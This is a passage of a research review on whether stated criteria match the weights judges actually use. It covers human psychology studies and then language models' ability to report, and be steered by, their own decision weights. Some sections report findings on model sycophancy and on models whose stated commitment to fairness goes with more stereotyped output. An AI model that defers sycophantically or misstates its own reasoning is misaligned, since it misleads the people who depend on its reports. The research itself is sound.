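The change was concentrated among students who had taken fewer art courses, though data on courses covered only 35 students and the difference between the two levels of experience was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found the same pattern in a 1989 study of political attitudes. Their explanation is that knowledgeable people hold beliefs that mostly favor the same conclusion, so whichever ones they mention support the opinion they already had. Wilson and colleagues also expect little effect for simple objects such as can openers, because the reasons people can think of for liking one are probably the real reasons.

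A researcher phoned the students an average of 25 days after the experiment to ask whether they had kept their poster, hung it up and still liked it. Those who had written reasons were less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues infer that the reasons had faded from memory, and that the students had returned to their usual way of evaluating pictures and regretted their choice. But students who wrote reasons and still chose an art poster were also less satisfied than those who chose one without writing reasons, averaging −0.10 compared with 0.23 on a standardised scale. Regret at having switched to a humorous poster cannot explain that difference. However, the groups are small, and which group a student was in depended partly on the poster they chose.

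### Shifted weights or unsteady ones?

Wilson and colleagues think that writing reasons leads people to give more weight to features they can describe and less to those they can't. But ratings of five posters are too few to estimate anyone's weights, and the results also fit another explanation. Writing reasons may have pulled students in different directions, depending on what each thought to write. The gap between a student's highest and lowest ratings was about as wide in both groups, so those who wrote reasons still had clear preferences, but they agreed less about which posters were good. Their ratings of the Monet had a standard deviation of 2.84, compared with 1.66 among the other students.

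Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, measured the weights directly. In one study, people rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, such as whether the nose was straight or crooked. Six features with two versions each give 64 combinations, and showing each combination once keeps the features uncorrelated. A second study used 60 yearbook photographs, which the researchers described along six dimensions derived from multidimensional scaling, a technique that maps items by similarity. In both studies, half the participants thought about why they liked each face before rating it. The researchers then regressed each person's ratings on the features or dimensions.

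They found that reasoning made the weights more variable and inconsistent. This is different from a steady shift towards whatever is easy to say, but compatible with it. If the easiest thing to mention is a crooked nose on one face and the eyes on another, a person who gives reasons each time may weigh the same feature differently from face to face.

In a regression, changes in a judge's weights can easily look like random error. Suppose a judge's scores depend only on three uncorrelated cues, each scaled to have a standard deviation of one, with weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. A regression would predict the scores perfectly. Now suppose that in each case, every weight is independently set at random to 0.4 above or below its original value. Given enough cases, the regression would still recover average weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, but the correlation between actual and predicted scores would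 fall from 1 to about 0.80. The judge would seem to be applying the same policy carelessly, even though the policy had changed with every case.

Explaining its reasons can also change a language model's choices. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that doing so made GPT-4 more willing to wait for a larger reward.

### Criteria that follow the candidate

People can also adjust their criteria to justify a choice they already favour. In one of a series of hiring experiments that the psychologists Uhlmann and Cohen ran in 2005, evaluators considered a man or a woman for police chief, described as either streetwise or well educated. They rated whichever credentials the man had as more important for the job, though they did not think he had better qualities than a woman with the same description.

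This kind of bias shows up only over many decisions, because in any single decision an evaluator can reasonably think that a police chief needs education, or that street experience matters more. Suppose an evaluator gives men 1.5 points for either credential but gives women 0.5. A regression across many applicants would give the two credentials equal weight and add one point for being a man, even though the evaluator's explanations mentioned only credentials.

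In six studies of hiring and college admissions, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004, *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*) found that people justified sex- or race-biased choices by inflating the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications relative to competitors'. They call this casuistry. It let people favour a group while appearing unbiased, even to themselves. The studies included evaluators who favoured other groups as well as evaluators who favoured their own.

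A later attempt to replicate the hiring result failed. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined materials from Uhlmann and Cohen's 2005 study with others from their 2007 paper and used a much larger sample. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which hiring criteria people endorsed. Male evaluators slightly favoured women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed almost no preference. Of 194 scientists who had forecast the result, 184 expected male evaluators to discriminate against women.

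However, the criteria still depended somewhat on the candidate. Participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that favoured women, the reverse of the original pattern. Tierney and colleagues suggest that some men were trying not to appear sexist. They base this partly on the finding that people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women. If so, people may still choose criteria to suit the candidate they prefer, even though their preference has changed. This evidence comes from one subgroup, so it is much weaker than evidence of an effect across all participants would be.

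### Committing before seeing the evidence

If people adjust their criteria to suit a candidate, fixing the criteria before they know who the candidate is should stop them. In another of their 2005 experiments, Uhlmann and Cohen had evaluators commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and these evaluators did not discriminate. Tierney and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so their work doesn't show whether the result replicates. But their other results make the effect of commitment harder to test, because if evaluators don't favour men to begin with, there is no bias for it to correct.

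*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) provides better evidence. Participants read about two studies of whether children do better in day care or at home. One study assigned children to a type of care at random, and the other compared children who were statistically similar. Some participants said which method they thought was more valid before they learned what the studies had found. Participants who had not committed in this way tended to reject a method if its result contradicted what they already believed about day care, but those who had committed showed no such tendency.

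The commitment also made people more willing to revise their beliefs about child care. The main result alone could reflect a desire for consistency, since participants had to judge the methods early and might have repeated the same answers later to stay consistent. Their greater willingness to revise their beliefs suggests that the standard they had chosen also influenced their conclusions. Ebersole had registered the prediction in advance, and Tierney and colleagues reproduced the result when they re-analysed the data, but this doesn't count as an independent replication because the participants were the same.

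Commitment can also make judgement worse. *In error* (Lewis, 2017) describes an experiment by the economists Falk and Zimmermann in which people who wrote down a first estimate before receiving more information ended up with less accurate beliefs. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to a desire to act consistently, which led people to neglect new information that challenged their first opinion. The same desire could explain why commitment helped in Ebersole's study, since people who have committed to a method feel bound to accept its results. Someone who writes criteria with a favourite candidate already in mind may have effectively committed to an answer, which they will then feel bound to defend.

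Reminding people of the relevant criteria is a weaker measure than having them commit to criteria first, and its effects seem to depend on exactly how it is done. Roy, Freeman and colleagues (2024) ran a contest that tested 30 interventions for reducing favouritism towards attractive people in a mock admissions task, with more than 20,000 participants. Only four succeeded. The most effective ones gave people concrete ways to focus on the relevant criteria and ignore the biasing information, but very similar interventions sometimes had different effects. Two of the four also reduced random error, so focusing on criteria can make judgements more consistent as well as fairer.

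### Why stating criteria sometimes helps and sometimes distorts

The experiments on reasons and those on commitment differ in several ways that could explain their different results. A student who explains why she likes a Monet has to find the relevant features herself, and some of what she likes may be hard to put into words. In the commitment experiments, the researchers had already named the cues, such as education or random assignment, so evaluators were unlikely to omit an important cue just because they couldn't describe it.

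The timing also differs, because the students wrote their reasons with the posters in front of them and Levine's participants thought of new reasons for every face. An accidental feature of one item could therefore become a criterion for judging it. Criteria fixed before the first case cannot be based on such features, so their weights should stay steady across cases. But the criteria can still be wrong. A recruiter who lists "experience" but omits "good judgement" because it is harder to define will apply the same distorted policy to everyone.

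The tasks also call for different kinds of thinking. In a study published in 2000, McMackin and Slovic had people judge advertisements and estimate the length of the Amazon River. Giving reasons made people worse at judging the advertisements, in line with Wilson and Schooler's findings, but better at estimating the river's length. People can work out the river's length step by step, whereas liking an advertisement is largely a matter of impression. If this distinction holds generally, stated criteria should help most when the judgement depends on facts that people can list and compare.

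Introspecting for longer doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions showed about as much attitude change as people who did so once. The kind of introspection matters more. In other studies they cite, people who focused on their feelings without trying to explain them did not show the same disruption in their attitudes.

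None of these experiments separates all the possible causes. That would require varying whether people state criteria once or for each case, and whether the cues are easy or hard to describe, with enough cases to estimate how people weigh the cues. Levine and colleagues came closest by measuring weights, but they tested only reasons given case by case. It is reasonable to infer from their results and Ebersole's that stating criteria once in advance would steady the weights, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

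### Following a policy

Stating criteria can change how people judge only if they can follow the criteria they stated. They often can when there are only a few clearly labelled cues. When Brehmer and Qvarnström told people how heavily to weigh two cues, people weighted them in roughly those proportions. But social judgements seem much harder to control.

The newsletter of the Brunswik Society (1996), an association of researchers who use the lens model, describes a series of studies by John Gillis and Frank Bernieri. They filmed pairs of students who had just met, then asked other people to watch clips of less than a minute and judge how well each pair got along. These judgements correlated modestly (0.20 to 0.30) with what the students themselves had reported. Whether the students were cooperating or debating, the judges relied mostly on how expressive they were, although expressiveness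 was a better sign of rapport when the students were cooperating.

Gillis and Bernieri told some judges exactly which cues to use for the best results. These judges did not become more accurate, but judges who instead learned the correct answers after making their judgements did. Gillis and Bernieri concluded that people could not deliberately apply a policy they were given for this task. They later noticed that this might be truer of women than of men, and a repeat of the study again found that men were better at applying a given policy, while women benefited more from learning the correct answers. This difference needs more evidence, because they found it by accident and described it as modest.

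A judge who knows that a gesture matters still has to notice it in a short clip, estimate how often it occurs and combine it with everything else on screen. The judges might have changed their weights as instructed but perceived the cues poorly, or they might have kept relying on expressiveness. Accuracy measures can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the researchers would need to compare the judges' revealed weights before and after the instructions.

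Gérard Chasseigne's experiments on ageing, described in the same newsletter, used simpler forecasting tasks. In one, 84 people learned to predict the weather from several cues, one of which stopped being useful halfway through. Older participants who saw only the correct answers kept using that cue, while those who were told it would become useless stopped. Instructions can therefore stop someone from using a cue even when experience alone does not.

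Some policies were harder to follow. In another task, people predicted the temperature of water from a boiler, and a higher value on one cue meant cooler water. Participants aged 76 to 90 could not apply this inverse relationship even after Chasseigne explained it. Those aged 65 to 75 found it easier, but apparently only because they counted instead of forming an overall impression.

### Showing people their own weights

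Judges who don't know their own policy might be able to correct it after seeing it. Researchers can show judges the weights their verdicts reveal, perhaps next to the weights that would best predict the truth. This is known as cognitive feedback. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into information about the task (how the cues relate to the truth), about the judge's own policy, and about how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. They concluded that the improvement in people's performance came from the task information. Showing people their own weights seemed to add little.

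This may be because a recruiter who learns that they give experience 25% of the weight doesn't know whether that is too much or too little. The feedback is useful only if they can compare it with something, such as evidence about which applicants did well or a policy they had intended to follow. Most research on cognitive feedback has tested whether it makes judgements more accurate, so it is weaker evidence about whether people who have stated a policy would use feedback to make their verdicts fit that policy.

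Gillis and Bernieri's result is an exception to the benefit of task information, since their judges learned which cues were useful but did no better. The type of cue may again explain the difference, because judges can readily use advice about a number on a page but may struggle to use it for someone's behaviour in a film.

### Separate ratings and formulas

Another way to help people follow their criteria is to have them rate each criterion separately. In three studies published in 2010, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues asked people to evaluate colleges or job applicants, either as a whole or one cue at a time. For the colleges, the sums of the separate ratings followed the cues more closely than people's overall ratings did. Some of that advantage is automatic, because only the ratings of the four cues can affect their sum. In the study of job applicants, rating cues separately generally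 led people to distinguish more sharply between the most and least relevant ones. People still preferred to give a single overall rating.

In Wilson and Schooler's second study, by contrast, students who rated every attribute of every course discriminated less between the courses. They had to combine the ratings in their heads, and may have been influenced by minor attributes they would otherwise have ignored. In the studies by Arkes and colleagues, a formula determined how much each rating counted, which may explain the different results. Rating every part of a case does not determine how much each part will count in the verdict.

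How the parts are combined has a large effect on accuracy. In 2013 Kuncel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of hiring and admissions studies that compared experts' overall judgements of applicants with the predictions of formulas using the same information. The formulas' predictions correlated with later job performance at 0.44 on average, and the experts' judgements at 0.28. Formulas also predicted academic grades better. The experts did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

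The lens model equation gives a rough idea of where the loss comes from. If experts weighed the cues as the formula did, but applied their policy with a consistency of 0.80, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's review, their judgements would correlate with job performance at 0.80 × 0.44, or about 0.35. Inconsistency would account for a little over half of the drop from 0.44 to 0.28. If the experts noticed nothing useful that the formula missed, the rest would come from using different weights. The split is approximate because these figures come from different sets of studies.

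An expert who states good weights and then forms an overall impression may weight the cues better but can easily still combine them inconsistently. Applying the stated weights with a formula removes that inconsistency, although people can still be inconsistent when they rate the cues themselves. The stated weights don't need to be very accurate for this to work because, as John and Edwards pointed out, different sets of positive weights often produce similar totals.

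## How well can models report the weights they use?

A language model can easily write a plausible list of criteria because its training data contain many descriptions of how people judge things. An accurate description of its own criteria may therefore reflect general knowledge rather than self-knowledge, like the human explanations that Nisbett and Wilson doubted. Researchers test for self-knowledge by checking whether a model describes itself better than another model describes it, or by giving it tendencies that can't be guessed from general knowledge and seeing whether it reports them.

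Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their answer to a given prompt, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it had not trained on. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama 70B's behaviour that they had used to train Llama, which is Meta's model. GPT-4o still predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

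Llama evidently had information about itself that the examples didn't contain. But as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, a model could answer such questions by working out its reply internally and reading off the second character. It wouldn't need to know why it would reply that way. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of self-knowledge, which leaves open whether ordinary models have it.

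Models can sometimes describe tendencies they acquired in training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although no example had described the tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small adjustment to a model can produce this kind of self-description. These results concern a general tendency and do not show that a model can report how heavily it weighs each cue.

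### Models with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report such weights. They invented 100 agents who each faced one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew each agent's five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the agent chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing the models the weights.

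To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices on behalf of each agent and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These revealed weights correlated with the agents' true weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models considered further choices but reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The researchers averaged ten reports per agent. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the revealed ones.

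| | Random preferences, GPT-4o | Random preferences, GPT-4o-mini | Native preferences, GPT-4o | Native preferences, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 | – | – |
| After training on the agents' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense could not have helped the models guess the random weights. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to want low ones. A fine-tuned model might have kept some of its original preferences, and common sense could have helped it guess those, so the researchers also asked the original models the same questions. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the fine-tuned models used. The fine-tuned models also could not have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices, because each choice and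 report took place in its own conversation.

A model could reach a correlation of 0.54 with fairly crude knowledge of the weights. Suppose it knew only whether an agent wanted more or less of each attribute, and reported every weight as either 100 or −100. If the true weights are spread evenly between those values, getting every direction right would give a correlation of 0.87. Getting 81% of the directions right would give 0.54, provided errors were as common for large weights as for small ones.

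In the second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement therefore didn't come from memorising the answers. The training also improved the models' reports of their native preferences, the ones a model has without training on an agent's choices. To test this, the researchers introduced 100 new agents with new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and the models chose according to what they already believed about these characters.

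The native preferences are closer to those of a judge in ordinary use, but common sense could again explain accurate reports of them. A model may choose a cereal for Jean Valjean using the same general knowledge it would use to guess his priorities. Some of the improvement could also come from learning how to use the scale. Models had to rate how heavily they had weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100, without being told that a negative number meant wanting less of it. A model that preferred cheaper options might answer 80 for price because price mattered a lot, getting the importance right but the sign wrong. A few dozen correct examples could clear up that confusion without giving the model any new knowledge of itself.

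Training can also help with a simpler kind of report. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to say whether outside information, such as another AI's answer, had influenced their own. In cases where a model had adopted a suggested answer, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion could pick out the influenced answer from a pair of one influenced and one uninfluenced answer 78% of the time. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 87%. An outsider can therefore predict much of what a model can report about influence, but not all of it.

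### Where an accurate report comes from

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random preferences on open Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Every size learned to choose as the agents did, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest came to report its weights accurately, and it learned to do so after it had learned to choose. Early in training, its choices correlated with the agents' weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own revealed weights at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between reports and choices, which the researchers could not explain.

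Language models process text through a stack of layers, and the timing seems to depend on which layers store the preferences. When the largest model could report its weights, it stored them five or six layers earlier than when it could not. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use preferences only if they are available early enough in the stack. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, which reported its weights poorly after ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

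They also measured how much the models used the same learned components to choose and to report. On a scale where 1 means identical reliance, similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This is evidence that accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure cannot show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

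Even if a model's reports and decisions share a cause, the model may not be observing itself decide. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. But they note, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that fine-tuning may have stored facts about the preferences, which the model then retrieves when asked. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants an accurate list of weights, unless a prompt changes the judge's policy. The weights might then change while the stored description stayed the same. Binder and colleagues found that when they altered a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, its self-predictions changed to match, though they tested this on simple properties of its answers.

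### Naming what decided a choice

People who read a judge's explanation usually want to know what decided that case, not how the judge weighs evidence in general. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied such explanations by having models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two software options. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high (for drugs, efficacy, adherence, safety and durability), and each was better than the other on at least one. The models gave their choice and then the attribute they said had mattered most, in the form "A. Safety."

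The researchers tested four models, each with and without reasoning before the answer, which made eight settings. For each setting and topic, they fitted a logistic model to 4,800 choices. In the logistic model, each attribute's contribution to a choice was its weight multiplied by the difference in its level between the two options.

Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety, 0.6 for durability and 0.3 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Drug B is one level better on durability and two levels better on adherence. Efficacy contributes 1.0 and safety 1.6 in favour of A, while durability and adherence contribute 0.6 each in favour of B. The net total is 1.4 in favour of A, which means an 80% chance of choosing A if the intercept is zero. Safety is the driver of this choice because it contributes most, even though efficacy has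 the larger weight.

The fitted models predicted 80.4% of the choices in new problems, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighed all attributes equally. But the attribute the LLM named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. When the LLMs instead rated how decisive each attribute was, in a separate conversation, the top-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. Cook and Stewart had also found that the way people were asked made little difference. The LLMs' answers were not arbitrary, since when Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the LLMs named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

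The 61.0% figure somewhat understates how well the LLMs did. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the fitted model predicted. In the 19.6% of cases where the LLM chose the other option, the driver was a reason against its choice, so an LLM that named a reason for its choice could not match it. If the LLMs always named an attribute that favoured their choice, they matched the driver in about 76% of the cases where a match was possible.

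Close trade-offs explain many of the other mismatches. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni took the attribute that contributed most to the option the LLM chose, and sorted the cases by the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions, which is 0.6 in the example. The LLM named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. When two attributes contribute almost equally, neither is clearly the most important, and a small error in the fitted weights can reverse their order, but mismatches are harder to explain this way when the gap is large.

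The fitted model could also have been wrong about what mattered. To check, the researchers took 314 cases in which the LLM had named an attribute other than the driver, and removed one attribute from both options. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to the same problem in the main experiment differed about 27% of the time because of chance or presentation order. Such changes affect both figures, so they don't explain the difference, but they do mean the named attribute may have had little influence of its own in these cases.

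Reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. The table gives averages over the three topics, calculated from Freedman and Toni's results.

| | Choices predicted, no reasoning (%) | Choices predicted, reasoning (%) | Named attribute matched driver, no reasoning (%) | Named attribute matched driver, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6 | 80.2 | 47.8 | 63.5 |
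| Qwen3-14B | 83.4 | 81.5 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 43.6 |

With reasoning, three of the models named the driver more often on every topic, while Ministral named it less often on every topic. Ministral's choices also became much harder to predict, so its fitted driver is a less reliable standard. Its reasoning setting is also a separately trained version of the model, so reasoning may not have caused the drop.

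The improvement in the other three models has two possible explanations. Reasoning that safety matters most may lead a model to choose the safer drug, changing its choice to fit its report. Or the model may choose as it would have anyway and describe the choice better. Match rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because Freedman and Toni fitted new weights for each setting. Distinguishing them would require comparing the weights between settings.

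### Questions about general tendencies

Models' reports about their general character predict their behaviour less well. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 25 models rated their agreement with statements about four personality traits and also responded to scenarios based on the same statements. Their ratings were poor predictors of their responses. Human personality terms might suit models badly, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 100 questions about ways in which models are known to differ. The gap between self-reports and behaviour remained for everything except verbosity.

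Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that models' answers match their behaviour more closely when the questions are specific. They tested 11 models for risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. Before each test, they asked the model either about broad personality traits or about the behaviour being tested, such as how it intended to play a particular card game. When the questions and the test were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias. Answers about personality were almost unrelated to behaviour.

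On implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more stereotyped responses. A judge's stated criteria may therefore not be good evidence that it is fair.

Moving the questions to a separate conversation weakened most of the relationships between self-reports and behaviour. The correlation for honesty, which the researchers tested by how well models judged and revised their confidence in factual answers, fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. But across all the tests, only two of the 11 models still gave self-reports that reliably predicted their behaviour.

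### Are models better at this than people?

Morris and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 for people choosing homes, who had no training on accurate reports. The fairer comparison is therefore with the 0.54 and 0.50 that Plunkett and colleagues' models reached before training. Plunkett and colleagues instead use the correlations of about 0.75 that the models reached after training, and describe the accuracy as similar.

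Even then, the measures differ. Morris and colleagues computed a correlation for each person, and people could score higher by knowing how most people weigh the attributes. That knowledge was no help with the 500 random weights that Plunkett and colleagues pooled. When Morris and colleagues pooled their own participants and allowed for differences between attributes, the standardised relationship between reported and revealed weights was 0.65 and 0.74 in the two studies of homes and 0.52 for films. These figures are more comparable to the models', though they are still not the same statistic.

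People also had a memory advantage because they could think back on the 100 choices they had just made, while the models began each report in a new conversation. Cash and Oppenheimer's figure of 0.52 for school choices, which also excludes credit for the common view, is close to GPT-4o's 0.54, but noise probably lowered their figure more. The size of the gap between stated and revealed priorities also depends partly on what one compares, as Chen and colleagues observe of people who rate AI responses. The evidence supports partial self-insight in both people and models, but it doesn't show which has more.

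Freedman and Toni's 61.0% is even harder to compare with human results, because most studies of self-insight ask people about their weights across many cases rather than what decided each case. Random guessing among four attributes would give 25%. Newer and larger models may do better than these figures suggest, because Atkinson and colleagues found accurate reports only in the largest Qwen3 model.

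### Reporting weights and changing them

A model's report could not have influenced its choice in either of the two main experiments. Plunkett and colleagues collected choices and reports in separate conversations, and Freedman and Toni had models choose before naming an attribute.

A simple formula shows why accuracy says so little about influence. Suppose that stating criteria moves each weight some fraction of the way from its revealed value, w, to its stated value, s:

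new weight = (1 − λ)w + λs

Stating a weight s changes the actual weight w by λ(s − w), so the model ignores what it has stated if λ is 0 and follows it completely if λ is 1. Experiments on self-report measure s − w, the error in the report, but they don't measure λ. For example, the imaginary hiring model gives school prestige 25% of the total weight but says it gives 10%. After it states its criteria, it might give prestige 25% if λ is 0, 17.5% if λ is 0.5, or 10% if λ is 1. The error in the original report is the same in all three cases.

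Training a model to report its weights could also change its choices. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the native weights from choices the models made before they were trained on accurate reports, so the higher correlations don't show whether the models still chose the same way after that training.

The sycophancy test by Kocielnik and colleagues comes closest to showing an effect of reporting. The researchers first asked models whether they intended to judge independently or to defer when uncertain. The models then answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again. Their stated intentions correlated with how often they changed their answers at 0.47 when the question about intentions and the dilemma were in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate ones. The models stated fairly similar intentions in both arrangements, but their behaviour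 in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, so something earlier in the shared conversation had changed what they did.

The questions alone may have caused this effect, without the models' answers, because each questionnaire described a policy and the models tended to adopt whichever policy they had been asked about. The test also measured only how often a model gave way, so it cannot show whether the model weighed the other person's opinion differently or became more compliant in general.

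## Does a model weigh cues differently after writing its own criteria?

A language model can use its own criteria because what it writes becomes part of its input. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains for psychologists how a model processes that input. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers then computes an internal state for every token. Through a mechanism called attention, each state can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model produces its answer from the state at the last position. The criteria it has written are among the earlier tokens, so they can affect the answer just as the user's instructions can.

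If a model writes its criteria before reading a job application, the criteria can influence its internal states for the application. If it reads the application first, those states are already fixed by the time it writes the criteria, so the criteria can only affect how the model uses them.

### What the criteria might do

The imaginary hiring model from the opening section gives a skill test 50 percent of the total weight, experience 25 percent and school prestige 25 percent. Suppose it writes that they should count for 60, 30 and 10 percent, and then judges applicants.

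The criteria might make the model give more weight to the cues they emphasise. If so, prestige's share of the weight should fall from 25% towards 10%, but rise if the list puts prestige first.

Written criteria might only make the verdicts less variable. Without a list, the model may apply a slightly different standard to each applicant, much as people did when Levine and colleagues had them think of new reasons for every face. A list could hold the model to one standard. All the weights would then grow by the same proportion, and each cue's share of the total would stay the same.

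Or the criteria might have no effect on the verdict. The model would weigh the cues just as it would have without them, and deleting them would make no difference. This could happen even if the model writes its criteria before seeing any applicant, when it has no verdict yet.

The effects can also occur together. If the model's logistic weights went from 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6 to 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, they would match the stated shares exactly, and the verdicts would become more consistent.

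No published experiment up to late 2026 appears to have estimated the weight a model gives each cue under all four conditions described in the opening section: no criteria, its own criteria, another judge's criteria, and unrelated text. The closest studies each cover part of the comparison.

### Reasons written before a choice

In an early experiment from 2023, Goli and Singh used conjoint analysis, a market-research method that infers preferences from choices between options with varied attributes. They had GPT-4 choose between 1,000 tokens, a made-up currency, in a month and a larger sum later. They varied the extra wait from 1 to 36 months and the yearly interest from 5% to 200%, and repeated the choices in 22 languages. GPT-4 chose the larger sum 16% of the time when it gave only its choice, and 34.5% of the time when it first thought step by step, typically listing considerations such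 as urgent needs, risk and other uses for the money.

Goli and Singh estimated a discount rate, δ, separately from a noise parameter, μ, which makes it possible to tell reweighting from greater consistency. Their equation can be rearranged as

log odds of waiting = (1/μ) × [ln(larger sum / smaller sum) − T ln(1 + δ)]

where T is the extra wait in years. Less noise makes the sums and the wait both count for more. Only a change in δ alters how much the wait counts relative to the sums.

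GPT-4's discount rate fell from about 1.83 to 1.29 in languages such as German, which can describe the future in the present tense, and from about 2.08 to 1.39 in languages such as English. These figures are the midpoints of 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. They imply that GPT-4 gave the wait 20% to 23% less weight relative to the money, so its policy changed and not just its consistency.

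The cause is less clear. GPT-4 may have given the larger sum more weight after listing its reasons, or it may have used the extra text to work out how good the offer was. Both options were in view when it wrote its reasons, and the reasons varied with the options. For example, it discussed risk more when the wait was longer. Goli and Singh had no condition with unrelated text or another judge's reasons, so the experiment can't show that the content of the reasons mattered. They also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which is far behind current models.

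Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, instead varied whether models reasoned before deciding or gave their reasons afterward. The models faced 640 dilemmas about which of two groups a self-driving car should save. Both conditions asked for reasons, so that request alone can't explain a difference between them. On a scale from 0 (never saving the larger group) to 1 (always saving it), models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first.

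Extra weight on the number of lives could explain this, but so could greater consistency. In a logistic model, multiplying every weight by 2.3 would raise a 64% chance of saving the larger group to 79%. The dilemmas also varied the people's age, gender, fitness and social status. If the models had only become more consistent, those cues would have gained influence in proportion, but the score measures only the effect of group size.

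The types of reasons models gave also poorly predicted how their choices changed. Models that reasoned first appealed less to consequences and more to duties than models that explained their choices afterwards, yet they saved more people. This may be partly because the researchers classified egalitarianism as a duty, even though models that mentioned it more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

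Writing out reasoning before a choice can change several aspects of how a model chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with and without an explanation before its choice. With an explanation, its estimated risk aversion fell by 45%. A scale parameter, which governs how closely choices follow the estimated values of the options, rose nearly fivefold. The model's bias towards options in certain list positions rose about fifteenfold, from 0.172 to 2.628. In Qwen 3 8B, another small model, the position bias reversed direction. Writing can evidently change the weight of a cue, such as list position, that the model has no reason to mention as a criterion.

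### Recognising a cue without using it

A model that lists a cue among its criteria must recognise it, but the cue may not affect its verdicts. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested recognition and influence separately in 500 invented scenarios. In one type of scenario, two sources gave conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked a model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

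The table gives results for six of the 13 models. The last three columns show how many percentage points each model's choices shifted when the researchers changed the sources' records, whether the reports came from independent evidence, or the timing of the reported events.

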